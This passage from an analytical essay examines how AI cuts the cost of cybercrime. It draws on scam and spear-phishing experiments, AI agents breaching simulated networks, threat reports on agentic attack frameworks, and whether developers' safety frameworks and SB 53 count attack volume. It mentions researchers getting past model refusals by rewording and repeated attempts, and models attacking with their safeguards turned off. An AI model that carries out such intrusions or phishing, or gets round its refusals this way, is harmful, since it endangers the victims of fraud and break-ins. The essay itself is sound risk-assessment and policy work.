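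They also tested whether a model could do the trust-building. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human. One was a university employee with six hours of training in the scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which added typing delays and small mistakes. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers, and the human partners persuaded 18%. Volunteers also reported trusting the agent more.

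With 22 people, the difference is about six volunteers. The two partners also recommended different apps, one a puzzle game and the other a productivity tool, which may explain part of the gap. The human partners did not have the months of practice that a real scammer has. Because volunteers had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, the experiment can't show whether an agent would hold a stranger's interest.

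The agent only had to do about as well as the human partners to replace their labor, though, and the result makes it likely that a 2025 model could do that for a week. This would mostly save labor for the syndicates, which already run thousands of these conversations. For a lone scammer who could never staff a compound, it is closer to a new capability. Both would still need people for the last stage, which insiders consistently said syndicates give to their most skilled staff because a mistake there can waste weeks of work.

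### Tailoring phishing emails

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that needs much less conversation. The researchers built a tool that searched the web for information about a person, wrote a profile, used it to compose and send an email, and recorded whether the person clicked the link. They tried it on 101 people, recruited mainly around universities, who thought they had signed up for a study of targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of email.

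| Email | Human work | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | Researchers reworded one message until it passed email filters | 12% |
| Written by human experts | Experts wrote one message for the whole group of about 25 | 54% |
| Written by AI | None for each recipient | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | A person could step in | 56% |

The kind of uplift depends on the baseline. Compared with ordinary spam, the AI emails had an efficacy uplift of 54 ÷ 12, or 4.5. Compared with the experts' email, the efficacy uplift was 1, meaning no gain, so any advantage must come from saved labor or greater volume. With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between AI and experts is roughly 28 percentage points, so "on par with human experts" is a loose description.

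Human help raised the click rate by two percentage points, a difference of less than one participant. This suggests an attacker could skip the review that accounts for most of the cost in Musser's model. The tool's research was accurate and useful for 88% of participants and wrong for 4%, an error rate a scammer can easily tolerate.

The click rates don't show how much time the tool saved, because the experts wrote a single message for their whole group. That message offered a research collaboration, which suited a group of students and academics. A more varied list of targets would need many different messages, which would add to the experts' work but not to the work of someone using the tool. Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing large audiences up to 50 times as profitable, if the attacker earned back the cost of building the tool. The researchers put a good deal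 of work into designing the tool, writing its instructions and getting around the models' refusals, although the refusals took only simple rewording and repeated attempts to overcome. An attacker would also have to turn clicks into money.

Tailoring a phishing email to its target helps less than the human time it takes might suggest. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants gave 1,436 ratings of AI-written phishing messages with four levels of personalization, and said they would open the link 37% of the time. The most personal messages scored 7.6 points higher than the least personal ones on a 100-point scale of convincingness, and each added level raised the odds of an intended click by about 28%. Going from the lowest level to the highest therefore roughly doubles the odds, which would raise a 30% chance of an intended click to about 47%. A criminal might not spend an hour researching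 each target for that gain, but would probably use a tool that did the research for pennies. However, *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), a pilot with 25 participants, warns that intended clicks are not equivalent to observed ones.

### Breaking into networks

Hours of labor are harder to define for hacking than for writing posts, because skilled people work so differently. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), professionals searched the same network for weaknesses, and each found between 3 and 13. The time they spent actively typing did not correlate with their success. Running time is also a poor measure of an AI agent's efficiency. One agent in the study declared the task complete in under 20 minutes, while the professionals were still finding weaknesses late in their allotted time.

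Another approach is to estimate how long each task takes an expert and then see which tasks a model can do. Clark's *Import AI 452* describes a study by the safety organization Lyptus Research, which assembled 291 hacking tasks with time estimates that ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from early 2026, succeeded half the time on tasks that took experts a little over three hours. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the models had a budget of two million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for each task. AISI has allowed up to 100 million in its longer tests, so the models might have done better with a larger budget.

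A model with a 50% success rate on three-hour tasks saves an expert less than half of the working time, because the expert also has to check the results. Suppose an expert gives the model a 3.2-hour task, spends 20 minutes checking the result and does the task by hand if the model has failed. The expert works 0.33 + 0.5 × 3.2 hours on average, or about 1.9 hours, which is 40% less than without the model. As with propaganda, the saving depends on how often the model succeeds and how quickly a person can tell whether it has.

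AISI tests models on longer attacks in simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In one of them, The Last Ones, an intruder has to complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are per attempt, but an attacker cares about the cost per successful attack. Opus 4.6 averaged fewer than 16 of the 32 steps and never got past step 22.

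Bowley (2026), in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, made that calculation for Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and Bowley put the cost at about $2,900 to $3,500 per success. A human expert working for 14 hours at British consultancy rates of $125 to $190 an hour would cost about $1,750 to $2,600. Bowley concluded that the human expert was cheaper and more reliable.

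That conclusion no longer held after AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. If each run still costs the same, doubling the success rate halves the cost per success to between $1,450 and $1,750, compared with $2,500 to $3,800 for an expert working the 20 hours AISI estimates. But this comparison prices human time at a law-abiding consultant's rate. A criminal who values their time at $20 an hour would count 20 hours as $400, so they would find the model more expensive even after the improvement.

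By December 2026 the price had fallen much further, even against a harder target. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The older GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Since no completed run failed, these median costs are close to the computing cost of a successful attack.

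Nobody has published how long a human expert would need for Zero Energy. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI spent five months building the network. Some news coverage compared those five months of human work with the model's fastest run, which took just over five hours. As a rough comparison, $168 buys about 80 minutes of an expert's time at $125 an hour. The model is cheaper unless an expert could break into a hardened network in that time, which seems very unlikely. For the criminal whose time is worth $20 an hour, the break-even point is a little over eight hours.

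Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that on Zero Energy the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The model saves labor for an elite team that could do the same research, but it is a capability uplift for nearly everyone else, who could not have done it in any number of hours. The two effects are easier to separate on The Last Ones, where an expert can follow the planted route in a known amount of time.

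In these runs a person supplied only a goal, but the conditions removed much of the work that a real attacker would face. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The models only needed to recover one administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password), so they did not have to find something worth stealing or make money from it. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and that a person steering the agent might improve the results.

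Outside a simulation, sorting through what a model finds can take more human time than the model saves. AISI used AI to look for weaknesses in one of its own computing environments. One model found a serious multi-step attack for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. Having models analyze the source code was easy to set up, but it became the most labor-intensive method AISI tried because experienced engineers had to separate the important reports from the noise. An attacker may need to do less sorting than a defender, since one working route is enough.

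## Whether cheaper attacks become more attacks

In the invoice fraud example, AI reduces the cost of an attempt from $1,000 to $70, but the fraudster doesn't have to make more attempts. They could send the same 100 false invoices a year in 100 hours instead of 2,000. The number of victims would then fall from five to four, because the AI-written messages are slightly less convincing.

Economists measure this kind of response as an elasticity, which relates a change in price to a change in quantity. For attacks, a simple version is

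attempts with AI ÷ attempts without AI = (cost without AI ÷ cost with AI)ᵉ

where e is the elasticity. The cost of a false invoice falls about 14-fold. If e is 0, the number of attempts doesn't change. If e is 0.5, it rises 3.8-fold, and if e is 1, it rises 14-fold. The original example, in which the fraudster fills a whole working year and makes 20 times as many attempts, assumes an e of about 1.1. Estimating e for a real crime requires data on what an attack costs and on how many attacks take place, and it is rare to have both.

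### What attackers do with the savings

When attacks become cheaper, attackers can make more attempts and also target poorer victims, so the number of victims can grow much faster than the amount stolen. Newcomers may also turn to fraud because it now pays better than honest work, which adds attacks even if existing fraudsters are already working at full capacity.

Attackers can also carry on as before and keep the savings. With labor counted at $50 an hour, the fraudster who still sends 100 invoices a year now works 100 hours and makes a profit of $53,000, where the same fraud used to lose $25,000. The number of victims would barely change. This is unlikely to last where newcomers can easily copy the method, because high profits attract them. It is more plausible in a business that is hard to enter, such as one that depends on trusted partners.

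In principle, crime statistics could distinguish these responses. More attempts by the same people would raise the number of attacks per offender, newcomers would raise the number of offenders, and attacks on poorer targets would lower the average loss. National totals of fraud losses combine all three effects.

### The invoice fraud with a limit on payouts

Suppose the fraudster can turn only ten successes a year into money, perhaps because banks keep closing the accounts that receive the payments.

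| | Without AI | With AI, no limit | With AI, ten payouts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts in a year | 100 | 2,000 | 250 |
| Hours worked | 2,000 | 2,000 | 250 |
| Successes turned into money | 5 | 80 | 10 |
| Amount stolen (dollars) | 75,000 | 1.2 million | 150,000 |
| Increase over no AI | | 16-fold | 2-fold |

The 16-fold rise becomes a twofold rise. AI still removes 95% of the labor from each attempt, but the fraudster has no use for most of the saved hours. If the limit were five payouts, AI would add no thefts and would only reduce the fraudster's working year to 125 hours.

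But a limit on the number of payouts doesn't limit their size. A fraudster who could find 80 paying victims but can collect from only ten will look for the richest ten. If those ten lose $30,000 each instead of $15,000, the amount stolen doubles.

The total stolen also depends on whether fraudsters each have their own limit on payouts or share one. If every newcomer can open enough accounts for ten payouts, three times as many fraudsters can steal three times as much. If they all depend on the same few money mules, newcomers mostly take payouts that existing fraudsters would have received.

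### Estimates for nine kinds of attack

Murray and colleagues, in a project led by the safety organization SaferAI, tried to estimate how AI changes the volume and success of particular crimes. The nine risk models they published in December 2025 cover:

- phishing by amateurs
- data breaches that start with purchased passwords
- the sale of access to hacked companies
- denial of service
- ransomware against small companies
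- ransomware against large companies
- sabotage of small infrastructure sites
- sabotage of large infrastructure sites
- espionage by a leading cyber power

For each model, human or simulated experts estimated how the number of attackers, number of attempts, chance of success and damage would change if attackers had AI that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty. Nine human experts did this for ransomware against small companies, in two rounds with a discussion in between. That model alone required 50 estimates from each person in each round. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the experts by playing five security specialists with different backgrounds.

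With the best AI of autumn 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine models. The number of attacks generally rose too. Volume uplift was largest for phishing and data breaches, both in these estimates and in a second set for a hypothetical AI that could solve even the hardest tasks in the tests. The second set may be the better guide to current AI, since AI systems released in 2026 have broken into hardened networks.

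The ransomware results fit the idea that cheaper attacks reach poorer targets. AI increased the number of attackers who went after small companies but barely changed the number who went after large ones. In the infrastructure models, however, AI added more attackers at large sites than at small ones.

Although attempts per attacker were never the largest driver of change, they didn't necessarily stay the same. To compare the drivers, Murray and colleagues calculated each factor's share of the total change on a logarithmic scale:

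share of a factor = |ln(ratio for that factor)| ÷ sum of |ln(ratio)| over all four factors

Suppose, with invented figures, that AI doubles the number of attackers and raises attempts per attacker by 20%, the chance of success by 50% and damage per success by 10%. Expected harm then rises 2 × 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.1, or about fourfold. On a log scale, the number of attackers accounts for 50% of the change, success for 29%, attempts for 13% and damage for 7%. A large volume uplift can therefore come mostly from new attackers. In the invoice example, the whole increase comes from one person making more attempts, but the models give some reason to think that this is the wrong source of the growth.

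The researchers warn against relying on their exact numbers, and the volume estimates deserve extra caution. As a check, the researchers ran the simulated experts on the small-company ransomware model. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Volume uplift multiplies two quantities, so if both were 70% lower, the result would be 9% of the human estimate. The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities.

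The phishing estimate, one of the largest volume uplifts in the project, has a further weakness. The experts based their estimates on how well AI does on two collections of hacking tasks, neither of which tests social engineering, the manipulation of people that phishing relies on.

Some of the reported declines may also come from the way the models calculate averages. Expected harm fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI of 2025 might get in the way of skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. For quantities, the models use

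average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline is between 10 and 200 attackers, most likely 20, which gives an average of 48. If a simulated expert raises the most likely number to 25 to account for AI, but gives a range of only 15 to 50, the average drops to 28. The model's estimate therefore falls by over 40%, even though the expert predicted more attackers.

### Britain's warning of November 2026

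Evidence from actual attacks is less precise but doesn't depend on forecasts. In a November 24, 2026 blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

Martin reports that organizations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs, built for companies to test their own security, let AI agents run hacking tools. The agency said Artex was getting the most attention. The FBI had already warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex, and it was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks in Britain caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold inside a network.

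The agency said none of the weaknesses were new. It also said the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, yet it mentioned "an uplift in capability". These last two statements can both be true if the first is about individual tools and the second is about the whole operation. A typical attacker could already download a program that scans for exposed passwords, but an agent runs it, reads the results and tries something else when an attempt fails.

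The agency said the frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and are cheap to run at scale. Most of these advantages save labor, although exhaustive searching may also raise the chance of success. For a beginner who couldn't have combined the tools alone, the frameworks would also provide capability uplift.

Martin compares the frameworks with human attackers only in general terms and gives no count of attacks, so the size of the rise is unknown. AI-assisted attacks can also increase without any increase in attacks overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that there were 1,000 attacks in both August and November, and that 50 of them used AI in August and 400 in November. AI-assisted attacks would have risen eightfold only because existing attackers changed their tools. Investigators may also have become better at recognizing the traces Artex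 leaves.

The agency's leaders think attackers are doing more than switching tools. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the threat was growing because attackers could now find and exploit, at scale, weaknesses that organizations had previously tolerated. His judgment is informed by the agency's work helping victims respond to incidents, and it matches the mechanism Murphy and Stone predicted for organizations with weak defenses. But without published numbers, nobody outside the agency can check how much of the rise this mechanism explains.

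The rise in attacks that the agency described began in September, although capable models had been available for some time. On September 22, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. A plausible explanation for the delay is that most criminals wait for a ready-made product, as they did with attack scripts. If so, the cost of an attack can fall for skilled users months before the number of attacks rises.

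### Google's threat reports

Google's threat analysts described a similar change during 2026. In February, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that AI was making attackers more productive at studying targets, manipulating people and developing malware. In May, Google described a shift toward "industrial-scale application" of AI in attackers' work. The next edition, in September, was subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy*.

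In the most striking case in the September report, a criminal group that had broken into an organization's cloud systems used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole passwords and access keys in bulk. The work took less than six hours. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* identifies the group as TeamPCP. CyberInsider reports that the AI agents managed the scans and fixed errors without constant human help, and took thousands of credentials from third parties. Google's researchers thought the case was significant because of the AI's speed and independence, since the techniques were not new.

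This is hard to convert into a labor saving because there is no estimate of how long the group would have needed without AI. It also doesn't show that the group made more money. A crew that can run a campaign in six hours could run one every day, but only if it can use or sell what it steals. Google found some evidence that criminals are automating that stage as well. CyberInsider describes a separate system called Recon, whose dashboard could organize and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets. Checking them is a step toward making money, but someone still has to find a way to profit from the ones that work.

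Attackers may also pay less than published prices for computing. SiliconANGLE reports that in April one attacker used a leaked access token to rent powerful processors at a victim's expense. In the invoice example, free computing would lower the cost of an attempt from $70 to $50.

Google draws on incidents its Mandiant division investigates, groups it tracks and activity its platforms detect. This is good evidence that particular attackers work faster with AI, but it can't show how often attacks happen. Google also had not seen criminals run a fully autonomous operation that found and exploited a previously unknown weakness in a real target. A Chinese-linked espionage group tried and failed to build an agent for exploring targets.

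The evidence of automation grew in the following weeks. On October 30, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave advice on responding to "machine-speed intrusions" that use Artex and similar frameworks. In November, Google reported that attackers were increasingly deploying autonomous multi-agent systems. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, now assumes that every attacker uses AI in some way and benefits from it. If he is right, researchers will soon have no attackers without AI to compare with, the same problem that trials have with their control groups.

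### Earlier changes in the cost of attacks

Researchers can also study the question through natural experiments, which are events outside their control that change one condition, such as the price of an attack.

One of them involves AI directly. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DCWeekly, a propaganda site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023 the site began using a language model to rewrite articles from elsewhere. Its output more than doubled, and it covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the newer articles about as persuasive as the older ones.

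This is only one site, and its operators might have expanded for another reason at the same time. More articles don't necessarily mean more readers. But the result is hard to reconcile with the view that propagandists had no use for cheaper writing, because they would have had little reason to publish more if distribution had been their only constraint.

The effects are much larger when a software weakness becomes public. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) used records from 11 million computers to find attacks on weaknesses that were still secret, then tracked those attacks after the weaknesses were published. The number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. Once the details were public, other criminals could copy a method that one group had kept to itself.

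Publication does more than save labor, though. Most of the later attackers hadn't known about the weakness, so publication gave them a new capability. The original attackers may also have kept the starting number very low by limiting their attacks to avoid discovery. The study shows how many criminals will use a known attack once it is easy to copy. It doesn't isolate the effect of cost, or of working attack code, which often appears some time after the announcement.

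Police operations against booters, services that knock websites offline for a fee, test the reverse case, in which attacks become harder to buy. In December 2018 the FBI seized several booters and made arrests. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) found that attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studied a later international operation. Its first wave of seizures, in December 2022, reduced attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, but the effect lasted six weeks at most. A second wave a few months later had hardly any effect.

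Customers could have switched to another seller during those weeks, and many of the seized services reopened within days under new addresses. A good share of the attacks still stopped, which suggests that many customers weren't very committed and that a little extra trouble put them off. Fear of arrest probably also played a part. The quick recovery shows that demand remained.

All these events suggest that attacks increase as they get cheaper, but none comes with the cost figures needed to calculate the elasticity. The propaganda site and the booters are also a poor guide to fraud, because neither the propagandist nor the booter's customer has to find a money mule afterward. The propagandist only needs to publish the article, and the booter's customer usually just wants the website to go down. Lower costs are most likely to increase the number of attacks in crimes like these, and least likely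 to do so in crimes like the invoice fraud with ten payouts a year.

### Noise and defense

Even where money isn't the obstacle, extra attempts can give attackers away. Britain's cyber agency found that the agentic frameworks were noisy, meaning that their activity was easy to detect, though it warned that future ones might be stealthier. If each detected attempt forces an attacker to replace servers and accounts, then

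full cost of an attempt = direct cost + probability of detection × cost of replacement

Suppose replacement costs $2,000, defenders detect 1% of manual attempts and 5% of a noisy agent's attempts, and the direct costs are those of the invoice fraud. The full cost falls from $1,020 by hand to $170 with the agent, a sixfold reduction instead of a 14-fold one. Defenders would have to detect nearly half of the agent's attempts to remove its cost advantage. Attackers can also make replacement cheaper. In the six-hour campaign, the agents changed internet addresses automatically and worked from the victim's own cloud systems, so their traffic came from addresses that looked legitimate.

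An agent's noise helps only organizations that monitor their networks. A bank with a security team may stop an agent within minutes, while a small company without one may not notice the attack until its files are gone. Noisy attacks on well-monitored networks are also the most likely to appear in the statistics.

Defenders can use AI too, but they may adopt it more slowly. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's NCSC, argued in the agency's *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers, although they can do much to prepare. Martin reports Chismon's view that autonomous defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on, and that AI-enabled attacks will probably grow in the meantime. One difference is that an attacker usually loses little when its agent breaks something on a stranger's network, whereas a defensive agent that mistakenly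 shuts down a hospital's booking system disrupts the hospital as an attack would.

Murray and colleagues left defenders' responses out of their nine models, partly because they expected attackers to adopt AI first. Their estimates therefore describe what would happen if defenses stayed as they were. If defenders halved the chance that an attack succeeds, twice as many attacks would cause the same expected damage.

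That much improvement may not require advanced technology. The British agency said that standard good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Organizations that follow its advice may suffer fewer break-ins even if they face more attempts, so a rise in AI-assisted attacks would not by itself show that harm was rising. Organizations that don't follow it are worse off than before, because an AI agent can now find within minutes a forgotten access key that might have gone unnoticed for years.

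## Whether safety frameworks and laws count scale

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. These frameworks can miss cheaper attacks for the same reason that uplift studies do. If a framework's cyberattack safeguards apply only when a model lets attackers do something they can't already do, a model could make ordinary attacks far cheaper without triggering them.

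Whether a framework or law counts scale can depend on its wording, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an AI agent breaks into small companies that have old software and no security staff. It uses only published weaknesses and stolen passwords, and each attempt costs a few dollars. Before the agent existed, criminals broke into 5,000 such companies a year and took $20,000 from each, or $100 million in all. With the agent, they break into 100,000 a year and take $2 billion. The total grows only because there are more thefts. The methods are not new, the victims are not well defended and no single theft is large.

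The rules for three of the companies come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The January 2026 wording of Amazon's and Meta's rules comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry group of leading AI developers. The table also includes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

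| Rule | What it asks for | Does the agent reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Scale: the model removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks | Probably |
| OpenAI, Critical | Something new: unknown weaknesses or novel strategies, against hardened targets | No |
| Google DeepMind | More harm than without generative AI, from high-impact attacks and at severe scale | Unclear |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No cyber threshold | No |
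| Amazon | More than public tools allow: new, high-value weaknesses | No |
| Meta, Cyber 1 and 2 | Automated attacks on well-protected networks, or with unknown weaknesses | No |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Scale: widespread economic damage from fraud | No, because it hacks |
| EU code of practice | Attacks that are both large-scale and sophisticated | Unclear |
| California's SB 53 | A minimum harm from a single incident | Probably not |

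### Thresholds that count scale

OpenAI comes closest to counting saved labor. A model reaches its High level for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI's two examples are a model that automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets and one that automates finding and exploiting weaknesses that matter in real operations. OpenAI's concern is that such a model could tip the balance toward attackers through volume uplift, meaning more attacks of existing kinds.

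The agent doesn't fit the example about whole attacks, because the small companies in the test case are not reasonably hardened. It fits the other example better, because it finds and exploits weaknesses in real victims' systems. The word "including" before the examples also leaves room for other ways to remove a bottleneck. Labor must have been the bottleneck in the test case, because thefts rose 20-fold. A skeptic could object that thieves are short of money mules rather than break-ins, but then the agent would not have raised thefts so much.

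OpenAI also has conditions for which kinds of risk it tracks. One is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that it could not be caused with existing tools, such as those of 2021. A harm can qualify because it was impossible at that scale, for that kind of attacker or at that cost. For example, criminals could break into small companies in 2021, but not into 100,000 a year for a few dollars an attempt. A rule can therefore compare AI with existing tools and still count saved labor.

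The harm must also be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At $20,000 a theft, even $100 billion would take 5 million break-ins, 50 times as many as in the test case. The agent fits the description of a High model, but its thefts do far less damage than the harm OpenAI wrote that description to prevent.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, and its announcement called the older framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework is harder to apply. Tier 1 includes material help with operations that use known methods of attack. Tier 2 begins when a model gives small organizations "substantial capability uplift" by removing bottlenecks to scaling, a phrase that here also covers saving labor. The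 agent uses known methods, as in Tier 1, and increases the volume of existing attacks, as in Tier 2. But the framework's example of a Tier 2 model also shows technical novelty, which the agent lacks, so careful readers could disagree about which tier the agent belongs in.

Meta's Cyber 3 threshold concerns total damage from "scaled long form fraud and scams". An agent that ran enough romance scams would reach it, even though criminal syndicates have run such scams for years. The agent in the test case does not reach the threshold because it steals its $2 billion by breaking in, but it would if it took the same amount through romance scams.

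### Thresholds that ask for something new

Amazon's threshold is the clearest example of a comparison with existing tools. It requires "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools, enough for a moderately skilled person to discover new, high-value weaknesses and automate attacks that use them. An agent that automated attacks using only published weaknesses would therefore stay below the threshold, however many companies it attacked.

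Meta's other two cyber thresholds and OpenAI's Critical level are even harder to reach. Meta's Cyber 1 requires an automated break-in to a corporate network that follows best practice, such as one with every update installed. Cyber 2 requires a model to find and reliably exploit critical, previously unknown weaknesses in popular software before defenders can fix them.

The emphasis on hardened targets makes sense as a measure of skill, because a model that can break into a well-run bank can presumably break into a neglected small business too. But models become good enough to attack weak targets first, and the harm can grow before they can breach hardened ones. Models breached the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks in that order, with the hardened one last.

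Microsoft's four levels partly fill this gap. In the Frontier Model Forum's table, Microsoft's Medium level covers a model that helps a low-skilled attacker with simple phishing. The model automates tasks such as choosing targets, but not the attack itself. The High level requires meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks. The agent does more than Medium describes, but each of its attacks does less damage than High seems to require.

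The thresholds also differ in whose gains they count. The Frontier Model Forum found that most of them concern attackers with little skill and that frameworks generally don't address what highly skilled attackers could do with AI. A threshold based on novices gaining expertise would not cover a gang that already knows how to break into companies and can now do it 20 times as often. The Forum also left open how to treat cumulative uplift, in which many novices together overwhelm defenders, as opposed to uplift that lets one attacker carry out a single large attack.

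Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. The January table still had an entry for Anthropic about enhancing or automating "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", but the company rewrote its policy in February. Anthropic now reserves the policy for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and deals with legal definitions of catastrophe in separate documents. One of these, a compliance framework for SB 53, has tiers for several risks, including cyber offense, according to Anthropic. Anthropic may therefore still have a process for assessing the agent, even though its main policy has no cyber threshold.

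### Baselines that move

Whether a model adds capability beyond "existing tools" depends on the date used for the comparison. Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks when it re-released its Claude Fable 5 model. One of the scale's examples is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would score as severe, but the same jailbreak today would score zero for capability gain because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

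If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, scoring stops and it gets the lowest rating, even if it works on many targets. This is reasonable when the model only reports a flaw everyone knows about, but less so when it exploits the flaw at every company that never fixed it. The draft does give some credit for saving labor, since its top score includes significantly accelerating experts. IT Brief New Zealand likewise reports that a technique can count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources needed for a harmful task. On that reading, a jailbreak that unlocked the agent in the test case would score above zero.

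Google uses a fixed baseline. A model reaches its cyber threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". According to a footnote, "additional" means relative to a world without generative AI. Because each model is compared with that world and not with the previous model, a series of small improvements can still reach the threshold. Expected harm can also grow with the number of attacks. The agent adds 95,000 break-ins a year, which cause $1.9 billion in losses. But each break-in is small, so whether they count as high-impact attacks depends on whether Google assesses them individually or together.

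The baseline can shift again when a company decides whether to release a model that has reached a threshold. Google may take into account what other public models can do. If a similarly capable model with weak safeguards is already available, Google would consider the marginal risk of releasing its own likely to be low. Each release may indeed add little risk, but if several companies reason this way, the agent's operators can choose among suppliers and pay lower prices.

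Anthropic puts conditions on the same argument. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and partly justifies going ahead by pointing to other developers' models, it must explain how its own models and safeguards compare. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

### The European code and the California law

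The EU code is a set of commitments that developers can sign to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy from an organization that evaluates AI models, follows the code closely. It describes the cyber risk as "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", which includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for attackers or increasing their potential impact. OpenAI uses nearly the same definition and lists "attack scaling" as one way the impact could increase.

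The agent lowers barriers and operates on a large scale, but its attacks are hardly sophisticated. It meets the definition if lowering barriers is enough, but not if the attacks must be sophisticated. Collier and Clayton observed that people call almost every cybercrime sophisticated, so the word may exclude less in practice than it appears to.

The code also leaves developers to write their own risk tiers. METR offers a sample one based on cost: an AI model reaches it by carrying out damaging attacks autonomously for no more than human experts would cost. The agent in the test case would seem to qualify. However, METR proposes to check this by asking whether a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours. That is a test of skill. A model could pass it while costing more than the expert, or fail it while attacking neglected companies for a few dollars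 each. (METR presents the tier as an illustration rather than a recommendation.)

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. To comply, OpenAI includes among these the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident".

The agent causes twice that amount of damage in a year, but each theft is only one 50,000th of the threshold. Whether the agent reaches the threshold therefore depends on what counts as one incident. No single break-in is large enough, but if one gang's campaign against 60,000 companies counts as a single incident, the $1.2 billion loss exceeds the threshold.

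Known attacks can still meet a minimum harm per incident. An AI-built equivalent of WannaCry, the ransomware that spread through unpatched computers, could easily pass the $1 billion threshold. Such a test misses the losses that attackers spread across many unrelated victims.

### What developers test

If developers test only for skill, they will miss gains in scale even when the threshold mentions scale. The Frontier Model Forum describes the consensus threshold broadly, as help that meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that low-skilled attackers need. But it recommends testing whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at planning attacks, finding unknown weaknesses, writing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a network and attacking hardened targets. None of these tests measures how many weak targets an attacker could reach in a week,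 or at what price.

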